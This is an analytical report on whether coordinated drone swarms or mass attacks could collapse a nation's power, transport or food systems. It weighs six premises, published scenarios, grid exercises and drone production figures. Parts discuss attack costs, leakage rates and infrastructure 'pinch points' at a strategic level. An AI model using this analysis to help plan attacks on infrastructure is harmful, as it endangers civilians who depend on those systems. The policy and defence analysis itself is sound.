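# Robot swarms and national infrastructure collapse: the scenarios, their assumptions and the evidence

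## What the claim says and the six premises it needs

The claim is that large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots, most of them flying, could damage a country's power, transport or food supply so badly that the country stops functioning. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke include attacks on infrastructure in their survey of how military AI might contribute to a global catastrophe, but they doubt that the deaths would reach a global scale. They also note that attackers do not obviously need autonomous weapons, since they have other ways to damage infrastructure.

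On the night of 13–14 May 2026, Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). On 16 November, Russia's Defence Ministry said it had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight. An attack with more than a thousand drones is therefore possible, but neither country collapsed, so such an attack is not enough by itself to cause collapse. The dispute is over what else an attacker would need.

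### Drones, infrastructure and autonomy

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, whether a pilot steers it from a distance or it follows a stored route. "Robot" is a broader term that also covers uncrewed ground vehicles and boats. Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply power, water, fuel, transport, communications and food. These systems depend on one another. Water pumps and telephone masts need electricity, many power stations need fuel, and delivering fuel requires roads, railways or pipelines.

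Such dependence makes cascades possible. In a cascade, one failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail too. If a power line drops out, its current shifts at once to the remaining lines, and any line already near its limit may drop out too.

Autonomy is the ability of a machine to do part of its task without a person steering it, and it comes in degrees. Maas and colleagues trace it to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, which found their own way to a target after a crew fired them. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a more recent system in Ukraine that they help to build. The drones navigate, exchange information and divide tasks, while an operator confirms the target and decides whether to strike.

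A drone can have considerable autonomy without responding to the drones around it. In June 2025, Ukraine sent 117 quadcopters against Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb. Operators steered them, and onboard image recognition took over when the radio link failed. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* presents the operation as an example of what autonomy can do even without communication between drones.

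### Swarms and mass attacks

Newspapers tend to call any large group of drones a swarm. When 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, some Western outlets called it the first swarm attack in history, a label that Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* rejected. The American analyst Zachary Kallenborn has done most to establish a narrower meaning. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he requires that the machines pursue a shared objective and autonomously change their behaviour in response to communication with one another. If people coordinate everything, either live or through preloaded instructions, he uses the term "drones en masse". A plainer term is "mass attack", which means many robots or missiles sent at once without coordinating among themselves.

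Three drones are enough to form a swarm if each acts on what the others report, as in a Ukrainian night operation from 2025. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, relays the account that Swarmer, the company behind the software, gave the Wall Street Journal. An operator marked out a search area and gave permission to attack. One drone then scouted, identified the target and plotted a route, and two others decided between them when to release their munitions.

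The salvo of more than 100 drones that Iran fired at Israel in June 2025 is an example of a mass attack. Crews loaded each drone's route before launch. According to Scientific American, the drones could not change course in response to events, and the usual model can neither send information back nor receive a new route. If defenders shot down half of them, the rest would continue on their original routes.

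Kallenborn gives three reasons why the difference matters. People can only keep track of so many machines at once, which limits a mass attack much more than a swarm, whose members take over some of the work. A defender can disrupt the communication between a swarm's members, a weakness that a mass attack doesn't have. A swarm is also harder to build. Anyone can fly shop-bought drones in large numbers, but making them adjust to one another is a serious technical problem, especially for groups without state backing.

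The principle behind that adjustment is simple. Most experimental swarms build on a model that the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published in 1987, in which every simulated bird follows three rules: stay close to the others, avoid hitting them, and match their speed. A flock forms without a leader. Extending this to aircraft that divide up tasks under fire is much harder.

The number of true swarms depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Kallenborn gave the thousand drones that drew pictures at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example. But according to Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, those drones flew a programmed pattern and did not interact, which by Kallenborn's own test makes them drones en masse. In Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), Kallenborn dated the first combat use of a true swarm to May 2021, when a small number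 of Israeli drones coordinated their searches over Gaza. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, applied a stricter definition and found no true swarm anywhere. They imagine two groups of 500 drones. In the first, the drones fly scripted formations under one operator, and each attacks the nearest enemy. In the second, the only one they count as a swarm, the drones keep a common picture of the battle and divide the targets among themselves, one apiece, with no central controller.

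Swarmer and Bates both have a commercial interest in this dispute. Swarmer sells the software that it says already works, and Bates heads a company that licenses the kind of software she says is missing. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has less at stake. In its commentary *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, Robert Tollast writes that swarms have not appeared on Ukraine's battlefields "on any meaningful scale" and that today's systems mostly let one operator run many machines.

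The boundary between mass attacks and swarms may also be shifting. A Ukrainian colonel told Janes, a defence information company, that Russia's regular combined attacks now include some munitions networked by radio, though he insisted that such an attack is still different from a swarm. The very large attacks on record are therefore mass attacks, or close to it, and they give little evidence of what a thousand machines could do if they really worked together.

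### A scale of outcomes

Collapse lies near the far end of a range, and much confusion comes from treating everything on that range as the same event.

The least severe outcome is local damage, where something breaks but the system around it keeps working. After Ukraine struck the bridge between Crimea and Russia in November 2026, the Kremlin called the damage minor and trains ran on schedule, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow*, which drew on a Reuters report. The next level of severity is a regional outage lasting days, in which a large area loses a service and then gets it back. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which had nothing to do with drones, was a short outage of this kind, since most customers had power again within a day.

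In national rationing, the whole country is short of a supply such as electricity for weeks or months, and the authorities share out what there is, as Ukraine has done repeatedly since late 2022. Rationing is miserable, but it is evidence that the state still works, because someone is scheduling the cuts, repairing the equipment and giving hospitals priority.

In this report, national collapse means that most of a country's people lack essential services for months and the state cannot restore them. Other definitions would put the threshold elsewhere. No drone attack has yet caused a collapse by this definition.

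The last step is global catastrophe, which Maas and colleagues define as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. They concede that any such threshold is disputable. Theirs falls within the range of an older definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which 10,000 deaths might not qualify and 10 million would. The Covid-19 pandemic easily passed this threshold. The collapse of a single country would not necessarily qualify, however many people died there, because the deaths must occur in several regions.

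### The six premises

To get from a fleet of robots to national collapse, six things have to be true.

1. Supply: the attacker can build or buy enough machines.
2. Coordination: the attacker can direct them together.
3. Penetration: enough of them reach their targets.
4. Spread: the damage travels beyond what they hit.
5. Persistence: the damage outlasts repair.
6. Social failure: society stops functioning as a result.

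Supply, coordination and penetration concern the attack, while spread, persistence and social failure concern its consequences. If the attack succeeds but the damage does not spread, the harm is local. If the damage spreads, a region may lose power for days. If it also persists despite repairs, the country has to ration. Rationing leads to collapse only if society also fails, which is not inevitable because people and governments adapt to shortage.

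Coordination does not require a swarm. An attacker can coordinate a thousand separate drones by planning their routes and timings, even if the drones never exchange a signal. But such planning has limits. The colonel who spoke to Janes said that Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones at once, but that after 200 kilometres they no longer arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react.

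Penetration depends on leakage, the share of attacking machines that defences fail to stop. Thomas Withington, an associate fellow at RUSI, says in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, about 10 per cent get through and hit their targets. At that rate, about 150 of 1,500 drones would hit. The figure is rough, and official counts cannot be used to refine it. Russia's reported total of 1,336 drones shot down is not enough to calculate a leakage rate, because Ukraine does not usually disclose how many it launches.

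All six premises concern ability, so they bear on how likely an attempted attack would be to succeed, but not on how likely anyone is to attempt one, which also depends on motive.

### The arithmetic of the chain

The claim needs every premise at once, so its probability is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the probability that the supply premise holds, p₂ is the probability that the coordination premise holds given that the supply premise does, and so on down the list. If each probability is 0.7, which most people would call likely, the product is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. If each is 0.9, the product is about 53 per cent. With five at 0.9 and one at 0.1, it is about 6 per cent, so one weak premise is enough to make the whole claim unlikely. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They show how quickly the product falls as premises are added, and how much it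 depends on whether a premise is given 0.7 or 0.9.

The most common mistake in this calculation is to treat the premises as independent, instead of estimating the probability of each given that the earlier ones hold. An actor with the factories to build a hundred thousand drones probably also has the engineers to coordinate them and the intelligence service to choose targets. If half of attackers are capable, with a probability of 0.95 for each premise, and half are weak, with a probability of 0.45, the average for each premise is still 0.7. But the capable attackers succeed about 74 per cent of the time and the weak ones less than 1 per cent, so the overall figure is about 37 per cent, three times what multiplying the averages gives.

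The truth of one premise can also make another less likely. A large fleet is hard to hide, and a country that detects one in advance can strengthen its defences and stockpile spare parts. Maas and colleagues think terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack on such a scale undetected.

The other misuse is to split the claim into too many steps. Almost any event looks improbable when it is divided into enough steps and each is given a moderate probability. For example, someone could divide persistence into a shortage of parts, a shortage of crews and a delay in transport, and give each a probability of 0.8. This would lower persistence from 0.7 to about 0.51, and the total by about a quarter, without any new evidence about repair. Some writers on forecasting call this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split claims this way seldom give any step a probability as high as 0.99, even when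 the earlier steps make it nearly certain, and they tend to leave out other ways the same outcome could happen.

There is at least one such route here, because heavy direct damage could partly replace spread. In November 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukrainian strikes had put more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity out of service, a figure that Reuters could not verify, as Fakti.bg notes. If he was right, the strikes did this without a cascade, since a burning refinery does not overload the next one. If every premise stays at 0.7, and direct damage alone would be heavy enough in 40 per cent of the cases where damage fails to spread, the fourth step rises from 0.7 to 0.82 and the whole chain from about 12 per cent to about 14. Even that small gain is overstated, because an attacker relying on direct damage must hit far more of the system. That takes more machines and more of them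 getting through, so the probabilities for supply and penetration ought to fall.

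## The scenarios that have been proposed

Most published scenarios of a drone catastrophe involve drones killing people directly. Fewer involve drones disabling the infrastructure people need to survive, and some writers treat arguments about one kind of scenario as if they also applied to the other.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The best-known scenario comes from the short film *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from new technology, released it in 2017, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell presented it at a UN meeting on conventional weapons. In the film, tiny drones recognise their victims and kill them with small explosives. Their manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of them can wipe out half a city, as Kallenborn recounts in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. According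 to Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry*, drones also kill 11 US senators from one party, and the intelligence agencies cannot tell who sent them.

The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn. He quotes Russell's explanation of its point, that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". The film illustrates this idea but is not evidence for it, since its makers decided what the drones could do.

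Anthony Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay that sets out the same institute's position, classes drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre defines such a weapon as one that lets a single person kill many people with very little support. A swarm fits this definition because one person can launch any number of drones, whereas deaths from guns and tanks rise roughly in line with the number of people fighting.

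Aguirre thinks that factories could soon make small anti-personnel drones for about $100 each. He doubles that to cover delivery and assumes that half the drones kill someone, so each death costs $400. At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. The film's $25 million would be enough to kill 62,500 people, or half of a small city. Aguirre compares this with nuclear warheads, which he says cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each, on top of billions for development.

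Maas and colleagues compare his figures with published estimates for nuclear weapons, which put an American B61 bomb at about $4.9 million and a North Korean warhead at between $18 million and $53 million. They conclude that, on cost alone, swarms might look somewhat worse than most existing weapons of mass destruction. An attacker might still find swarms easier to obtain, because making them depends less on materials that governments control.

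The result depends heavily on Aguirre's success rate, for which he gives no evidence. If one drone in ten killed someone, the same 100,000 deaths would take a million drones and cost $200 million. Withington's rule of thumb is also that one in ten gets through, but it comes from attacks on countries with air defences. A crowd in the street has none, so one in ten may be too low for Aguirre's scenario.

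Kallenborn reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with a different argument. The US government alone uses 20 definitions of a weapon of mass destruction, so he asked why people set such weapons apart. He found three reasons: the weapons can kill on a huge scale, they cannot spare civilians, and they work by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drones do not meet the third criterion because they carry ordinary bombs and guns. Only armed, fully autonomous swarms meet the first two, since in his judgement software could not yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

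He illustrates the scale with an imagined force of 10,000 drones, each carrying large bombs and missiles. Such a force could kill a great many people, but its drones have little in common with the cheap machines in the film. In his article for the Modern War Institute, he instead cites the American company Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later, and says that such drones could inflict mass casualties if they carried bombs. Intel's flights show that one operator can keep thousands of drones in the air together, but not that the drones could find targets or get past defences.

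Kallenborn also thinks swarms would be very effective against soft targets such as crowds and infantry, but a poor strategic deterrent. To deter an enemy, a state must convince it that acting will bring terrible harm. He argues that defenders have too many ways of stopping drones for a swarm to pose such a convincing threat. He cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, though he concedes that nobody was sure how well they worked. Threatening to wreck a country's economy is a strategic threat of this kind, so his doubts weaken the case for national collapse.

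### Turchin's conditions

In a 2018 manuscript, Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, the question is larger still. Turchin took five common objections to the idea and turned each into a condition that would have to hold for drone swarms to become a global risk:

- Drones are expensive. They would have to cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will come first. It would have to arrive at least several years after small machines can steer themselves as well as a self-driving car.
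- Drones cannot fly far. They would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres.
- Defence is easy. The drones would have to get through defences and outnumber their targets.
- Nobody would build such an army and use it on civilians. It would take cheap mass production together with conditions such as an arms race, a cyberattack or a mistaken command.

This is a good way to treat an objection, because it shows what would have to change for the objection to fail. Turchin's estimate that the chance of extinction by drone swarm is about 1 per cent is less useful, because he does not show how he arrived at it.

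He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. His main example is a world war in which the combatants also use nuclear and biological weapons. According to Maas and colleagues, an earlier paper he wrote with David Denkenberger also argued that large drone armies would probably cause broad instability rather than global destruction.

In Turchin's scenario, civilisation collapses because so many people die that the survivors lose the technologies they need. An attacker who only wanted to cut off a country's electricity would have to meet fewer of Turchin's conditions. Range and defences would still matter, but the drones would not have to cost less than $1 each, because the attacker would not need one for every inhabitant. Turchin sets no condition about repair, since a scenario about killing people does not need one.

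### People and infrastructure as targets

Aguirre expects an attacker to leave infrastructure alone. He argues that swarms, unlike nuclear weapons, would leave territory "relatively undamaged and quickly inhabitable", and that this makes them more tempting to anyone who wants to seize it. An attacker with that aim would want the power stations to keep working.

If N drones each have a probability s of killing one person, the expected number of deaths is N × s. With Aguirre's figures, that is 200,000 × 0.5, or 100,000, and doubling the number of drones would double the expected number of deaths. Damage to a power grid is not proportional to the number of lines lost, because losing one line may make no difference while losing a second may start a cascade of failures.

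A country also has far fewer power stations, refineries and bridges than people, so an attacker who targets infrastructure needs fewer machines and can meet the supply premise more easily. These targets are fixed, and a drone does not need to recognise a face to reach a building, which removes much of the reason for making it autonomous. But fixed targets also help the defender, because guns and nets can protect a refinery but cannot be put around every pedestrian.

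A charge that kills a person may do little damage to a large machine or a concrete structure, so the $100 drone is probably useless against such targets, and each drone would have to cost more.

The biggest difference between attacking people and attacking infrastructure is that equipment can be repaired. Deaths are permanent, so the toll of an attack on people can only rise, but damage to equipment builds up only if the attacker breaks things faster than crews can repair them. A mass killing might take a single night, while keeping a country without power would probably require repeated attacks. The cost of a long blackout therefore can't be estimated from a low cost per death, and could be higher or lower.

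### The "unstoppable" swarm

Steven Bucci's *Drone Swarms Aren't Science Fiction. America Must Meet This Threat* does include infrastructure among the targets. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, dates the commentary to 28 September 2022. Despite the title, Bucci calls his story "still a bit of science fiction". In it, a drug cartel or an East European crime syndicate assembles 2,000 to 3,000 drones, or perhaps as many as 10,000, and attacks an oil facility, a military base and a group of warships, all outside the United States. It then works through a list of further targets until the US government gives in.

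According to Bucci, a swarm of 1,000 drones could already overwhelm the defences of any major target in the United States, and could disrupt a large city "for a significant amount of time". He says a swarm of 10,000 "would be unstoppable". The only figure he offers in support is the price of a thousand camera drones on Amazon, just over $2 million. This suggests that a rich criminal group could buy the drones, but not that the drones could fly far enough, do enough damage or work together.

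Bucci's claim about a thousand drones is easier to assess now than it was in 2022. Russia used more than 1,500 drones in its attack of May 2026, and Ukraine continued to function. Russia presumably spread them over many targets, so the attack does not show what a thousand drones would do to a single site.

"Unstoppable" is also ambiguous. Bucci is probably right if he means that some drones would always get through, since a force of 10,000 would score about 1,000 hits at Withington's 10 per cent hit rate, but some would get through in much smaller attacks too. If he means that the victim would have to give in, he doesn't argue for it, and Ukraine was still striking back in November 2026 after years of bombardment.

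Bucci chose criminals as the attackers because they are hard to deter. He says China has the means to attack, but other states can deter it because it has an economy and a territory to lose, whereas a cartel has no headquarters to bomb. But Maas and colleagues expect that a stateless group would struggle to prepare a very large attack undetected. Bucci replies that such groups have more money than most countries, but he gives no figures. Even if the attackers succeeded, the outcome in his story is a change in American policy, not the collapse of a country.

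Planners have considered swarms of more than ten thousand. Maas and colleagues note that in 2020 the US Navy discussed tactics for "super swarms" of up to a million drones, though preparing for a swarm of that size does not mean the Navy expects to see one.

### Attacks on pinch points

The scenario closest to the claim of infrastructure collapse takes up one paragraph of *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the survey by Maas and colleagues. They consider three ways terrorists might use autonomous weapons: to attack the public directly, to deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons by drone, and to attack critical infrastructure whose failure would cause a global catastrophe.

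The infrastructure route relies on what Maas and colleagues call "pinch points", places that carry or produce so much of what the world uses that trouble there affects countries far away. Their examples are internet connection points, narrow shipping canals and breadbasket regions, which grow much of the world's grain. An attack interrupts the flow at one of these places, and countries that depend on it run short. The shortage then causes further failures, and these knock-on effects do most of the harm. They think even a temporary interruption could cause a regional or global disaster.

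Maas and colleagues cite the war in Yemen as a precedent, where non-state groups used drones against oil pipelines and airports. Those attacks show that such groups can reach and damage infrastructure, but Maas and colleagues do not trace how such damage could lead to a wider disaster.

Two of their examples depend on physical after-effects instead of trade. An attack on nuclear power stations might spread fallout and contaminate land and food. An attack on a future geo-engineering programme to cool the planet might cause a "termination shock", a very rapid return of the warming that the programme had held back. This could happen only if governments had first built such a programme and come to depend on it.

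They also mention an attack that severely weakens the world's ability to respond to a catastrophe already under way or about to begin. An attack on transport during a severe pandemic, for example, could delay deliveries of medicine and food. The drones would worsen a disaster they did not cause, much as Turchin expects them to do in a world war.

Maas and colleagues doubt that such attacks require autonomous weapons. This is a strong objection if the question is how much danger autonomy adds, but it is weaker against the broader claim about cheap robots, which does not depend on autonomy.

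A weapon that is cheaper or available to more people can also raise a risk, even if other weapons could do the same damage. Maas and colleagues allow that swarms might compete with other weapons for mass killing because more attackers could get them. Applying this point to infrastructure would require comparing what drones and older methods cost for the same amount of damage, which they do not attempt.

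They are also unsure whether the "widespread global chaos" they consider possible would kill a million people. A country could collapse with far fewer deaths, so this doubt doesn't settle the claim about national collapse.

The pinch-point scenario does not establish the national claim either. A temporary interruption might shock world trade, but collapse, as defined here, requires months without essential services. Much of the harm might also fall outside the country under attack, spread across many importing countries, some of which would have stocks or other suppliers. The same attack could cause famine in a poor country that imports most of its grain but only minor disruption in a rich one with large stocks.

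The table compares the main scenarios. Its last column gives the premises for which the scenario offers little or no argument.

| Scenario | Attacker | Number of machines | Target | Claimed result | Premises assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | Unidentified | $25 million worth for half a city | Politicians and other people | Assassinations and mass killing | Supply, coordination, penetration |
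| Aguirre | One person or a small group; a state | 200,000, from his figures | People | 100,000 deaths for $40 million | Coordination, penetration |
| Kallenborn | A state, possibly terrorists | 10,000 in his example | Crowds and infantry | Mass casualties | Supply of heavily armed drones |
| Turchin | States in a world war, among others | Tens of billions | Everyone | Extinction (about 1 per cent), or more probably a part in a wider collapse | Social failure |
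| Bucci | A cartel or crime syndicate | 2,000 to 10,000 | An oil facility, a base and ships, then further targets | The United States gives in | Coordination, penetration, social failure |
| Maas and colleagues | Terrorists or other malicious actors | Not given | Pinch points of global supply | Regional or perhaps global disaster | Supply, penetration, spread |

None of these writers argues for all six premises. Those who give a number of drones do not discuss how quickly a country could repair the damage. Maas and colleagues examine the effects on infrastructure in the most depth but do not say how many drones an attacker would need.

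### Exercises

Officials and utilities also rehearse drone attacks. On 13 October 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy organisation, ran a three-hour exercise in Grand Forks, North Dakota. In the scenario, drones with explosives attacked people leaving a hockey game in the fictitious town of Minor Spoon. Other drones cut off power to the town and the surrounding area, and a third wave damaged the nearby air base. Teams representing the base, the electricity company, the university and the city worked through the warnings, the attack and the recovery.

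The participants' first problem was finding out what was in the sky. Without good detection, they could not tell whether a reported drone was a drone, or whether a hobbyist or an attacker was flying it. Nobody had a record of what normally flew over the area, so unusual activity was harder to notice. Few participants had legal authority to stop a drone.

The same organisation held a larger exercise in Detroit in 2026 with the law firm Venable. More than 80 people took part, from American and Canadian government agencies, the police and private companies. This time the imagined drones attacked transport links, electrical substations and a crowd at a sporting event in just over seven minutes. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, detection was again the biggest weakness. A new law had given state and local officials more power to act, but participants said shortages of training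 and resources were slowing its use. American and Canadian agencies worked well together, but differences in their legal powers and procedures complicated the response.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grid, holds a much bigger exercise, GridEx, every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). A tabletop discussion followed on 20 November. The exercise tested the grid's resilience to a coordinated attack by a nation-state, in a scenario that included drones, military threats and a sporting event, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

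NERC published its lessons from the exercise on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. It described "growing concern" among grid owners and operators about drone attacks and about their ability to protect their equipment, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. NERC also recommended that military bases and the power industry work out together how reliable the bases' electricity supply needs to be. Exercises typically produce this kind of recommendation, because a base commander and a utility manager who have to respond to the same emergency discover what each had wrongly assumed about the other.

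But an exercise cannot show that the attack would work, because the organisers decide that in advance. In Minor Spoon the power failed because the organisers wrote the failure into the scenario. Nobody had to buy the drones, launch them unnoticed or get them past a defence. MRO's *GridEx VIII New Tools More Players and Options for Every Sized Utility*, a guide for utilities, describes a smaller version of GridEx in which each company chooses from ready-made "injects", the events its staff must respond to, and can leave out any that do not suit it. Assuming that the attack succeeds is sensible for training, since a utility learns little from one that fails at the start.

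Even so, people sometimes treat the exercise script as a finding. SkySafe's *5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* describes drone activity that contributed to load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running) and concludes that the exercise "showed that drones can be used to coordinate attacks" on infrastructure around the world. SkySafe sells drone detection, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

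The exercises provide indirect evidence about penetration. If officials in a country at peace cannot detect small drones, they will probably stop a smaller share of them than Ukraine does after years of practice. A much larger share might therefore get through in a surprise attack than the war in Ukraine suggests. The exercises provide far less evidence about persistence, because participants cannot find out in an afternoon's discussion how long it would take to replace the equipment.

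## Building and coordinating enough machines

Exercise planners can include any number of drones in a scenario. A real attacker has to build or buy them and then make them work together, and so far states have found coordinating drones much harder than building them.

### How price falls with output

Turchin's scenario needs tens of billions of drones, so the price of each one matters a great deal. He assumes that the price would follow a learning curve, with the cost of each unit falling by a roughly constant percentage every time output doubles, as workers and suppliers find cheaper ways to make it. He took his figure from an online calculator, which gives a sevenfold fall in cost for a thousandfold rise in production.

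A thousandfold rise in output is about ten doublings. For the cost to fall to a seventh over that rise, each doubling must cut it by about 18 per cent, since 0.82¹⁰ is about 1/7. A tenfold rise in output therefore roughly halves the cost. Turchin starts from the cheapest drones on sale in 2018, at $20, assumes that they cost less than $10 in bulk, and arrives at about $1.30 each.

The Pentagon is planning for prices to fall at a similar rate. Its Drone Dominance Program buys small attack drones in phases. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*, the Pentagon wants to increase its purchases from 30,000 drones per phase to 150,000 while the target price drops from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone. Turchin's curve would give about $3,200. The Pentagon has not yet received drones at the $3,000 target price.

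Real prices are available for the Shahed, an Iranian long-range attack drone that Russia now builds as the Geran-2. *From $300K to $70K* (Khomenko) describes leaked documents from 2022 in which the price starts at more than $370,000 per drone and drops to $290,000 for an order of 2,000 and about $193,000 for an order of 6,000. Between those two orders, the price falls by about 23 per cent each time the order size doubles. *Russia ramps up drone war with more than 6,000 Shaheds monthly* (Babaiev, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian intelligence source who told CNN that Russia was paying about $70,000 per drone by 2025.

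Practice alone can't explain a fall that large. If the price falls 18 per cent with each doubling of total output, output would have to rise from 6,000 to about 220,000 to bring the price from $193,000 to $70,000. Russia had built far fewer, since even 6,000 a month throughout 2025 would have added only 72,000. Part of the saving probably came from no longer paying an Iranian seller. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, from the American think tank CSIS, also mentions African labourers, Chinese components and an apparent preference for quantity over quality. It lists early estimates of the unit cost from $20,000 to $80,000, so any curve drawn through these prices is only a rough guide.

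A learning curve also describes how the same product gets cheaper, so the price of a $20 toy can't be used to project the price of an aircraft that can carry a heavy explosive charge across a country. That aircraft needs an engine, fuel and a much bigger frame. For attacks on infrastructure, the $70,000 drone is a better starting point than Turchin's.

### Forecasts and actual output

Limited production was one of the main reasons Maas and colleagues gave for doubting that drones could cause a global catastrophe. They cited a 2019 estimate from Janes that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was far bigger, at about 5 million consumer drones in 2020. They conceded that attacks on a catastrophic scale might become possible if that whole industry switched to making weapons.

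Turchin, by contrast, had used a forecast that was too high. It predicted sales of 67 million consumer drones in 2021, more than ten times the figure Maas and colleagues give for 2020.

The estimate of 2,000 attack drones turned out to be even further off. In October 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia was making about 2,000 Geran-2s and 4,000 faster, jet-powered drones every month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Decoys and reconnaissance drones brought the monthly total to about 10,000. By that count, Russia was making as many Geran-2s each month as the total number of attack drones Janes had expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Janes was probably counting large aircraft that fire missiles and fly home. An air force that relies on the Geran has to keep buying more because each one is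 destroyed on its only flight.

This growth took about three years. The main factory, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, produced 2,738 drones of this type in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (2024), which relays a CNN report. That is about 230 a month in 2023 and 640 a month in 2024, compared with about 6,000 strike drones a month in late 2026. Maas and colleagues had allowed for growth like this, writing that states might acquire far more drones if they came to see them as decisive in a war against an equal.

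Most of the recent figures come from Ukrainian intelligence, which has a reason to stress the threat, and its estimates vary. As late as August 2026, it estimated monthly output at 3,000 jet-powered drones and 2,800 Geran-2s, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Major Developments at Alabuga SEZ Point to Significant Expansion* offers some independent support for the general picture. It concludes that the factory makes far more Gerans than originally planned under its agreement with Iran, along with tens of thousands of decoys.

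### Why a single count misleads

Nearly all of the millions of drones often cited in reports about production are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small machines that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's forces expected to receive 3 million of them in 2025, along with nearly 15,000 ground robots, according to Zadorozhnyy (2025), in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. Early in 2026, the country's National Security and Defense Council said that more than 160 companies could together make over 8 million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). This figure measures capacity rather than output, but deliveries have risen too. By October 2026, Ukraine's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones of all kinds as in the same period of 2025, according to The Kyiv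 Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before (24 Kanal, *Россия планирует произвести более 7 миллионов FPV-дронов за год*, 2026). TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* cites Ukrainian intelligence for a much lower figure, a total Russian output of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. People use such totals loosely, and these two may cover different periods or different kinds of drone.

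If the higher figure is right, Russia makes about a hundred small drones for every long-range strike drone. A small drone can destroy a vehicle near the front, but most of a country's power stations are well out of its reach. In the first of the Pentagon's competitions, only 24 per cent of the drones managed to fly 10 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In the second, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. Russia's newest long-range drone, the Geran-5, flies about 950 kilometres with a 90-kilogram warhead (The Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile*). An attacker can smuggle small drones close to distant targets, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb, but the more drones it smuggles, the more vehicles, drivers and secrecy it needs.

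Decoys also inflate the totals. Russia builds them from plywood and foam for about a tenth of the price of a real Geran, and they count as drones although they do little damage. American totals can mislead too. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports deliveries to the US command for the Middle East, but more than 24,000 of those systems were defences against drones, and just over 1,300 were long-range attack drones.

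The United States is still catching up in small drones. It had ordered about 30,000 by September 2026 and planned to buy about 60,000 more. It aims to have more than 200,000 by 2027. At the average delivery rate for 2025, Ukraine's forces received 200,000 in less than four weeks.

China is harder to judge. It makes about 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief. TechRadar puts Chinese output at around 2 million a year, mostly cheap civilian models. That looks low, because 70 per cent of the 5 million consumer drones sold in 2020 would be 3.5 million. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that China has the industrial potential to make tens of millions of drones, or perhaps hundreds of millions. Neither his estimate nor TechRadar's shows how many long-range attack drones China makes.

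Production rate matters more than stockpile size if the attacker has to keep striking while crews repair the damage. In August 2026 Russia had about 6,200 Gerans in stock, enough for four attacks as large as the one in May. Once those were used, it would depend on its factories, and 6,000 strike drones a month allow an average of about 200 a night.

### What states, armed groups and individuals can obtain

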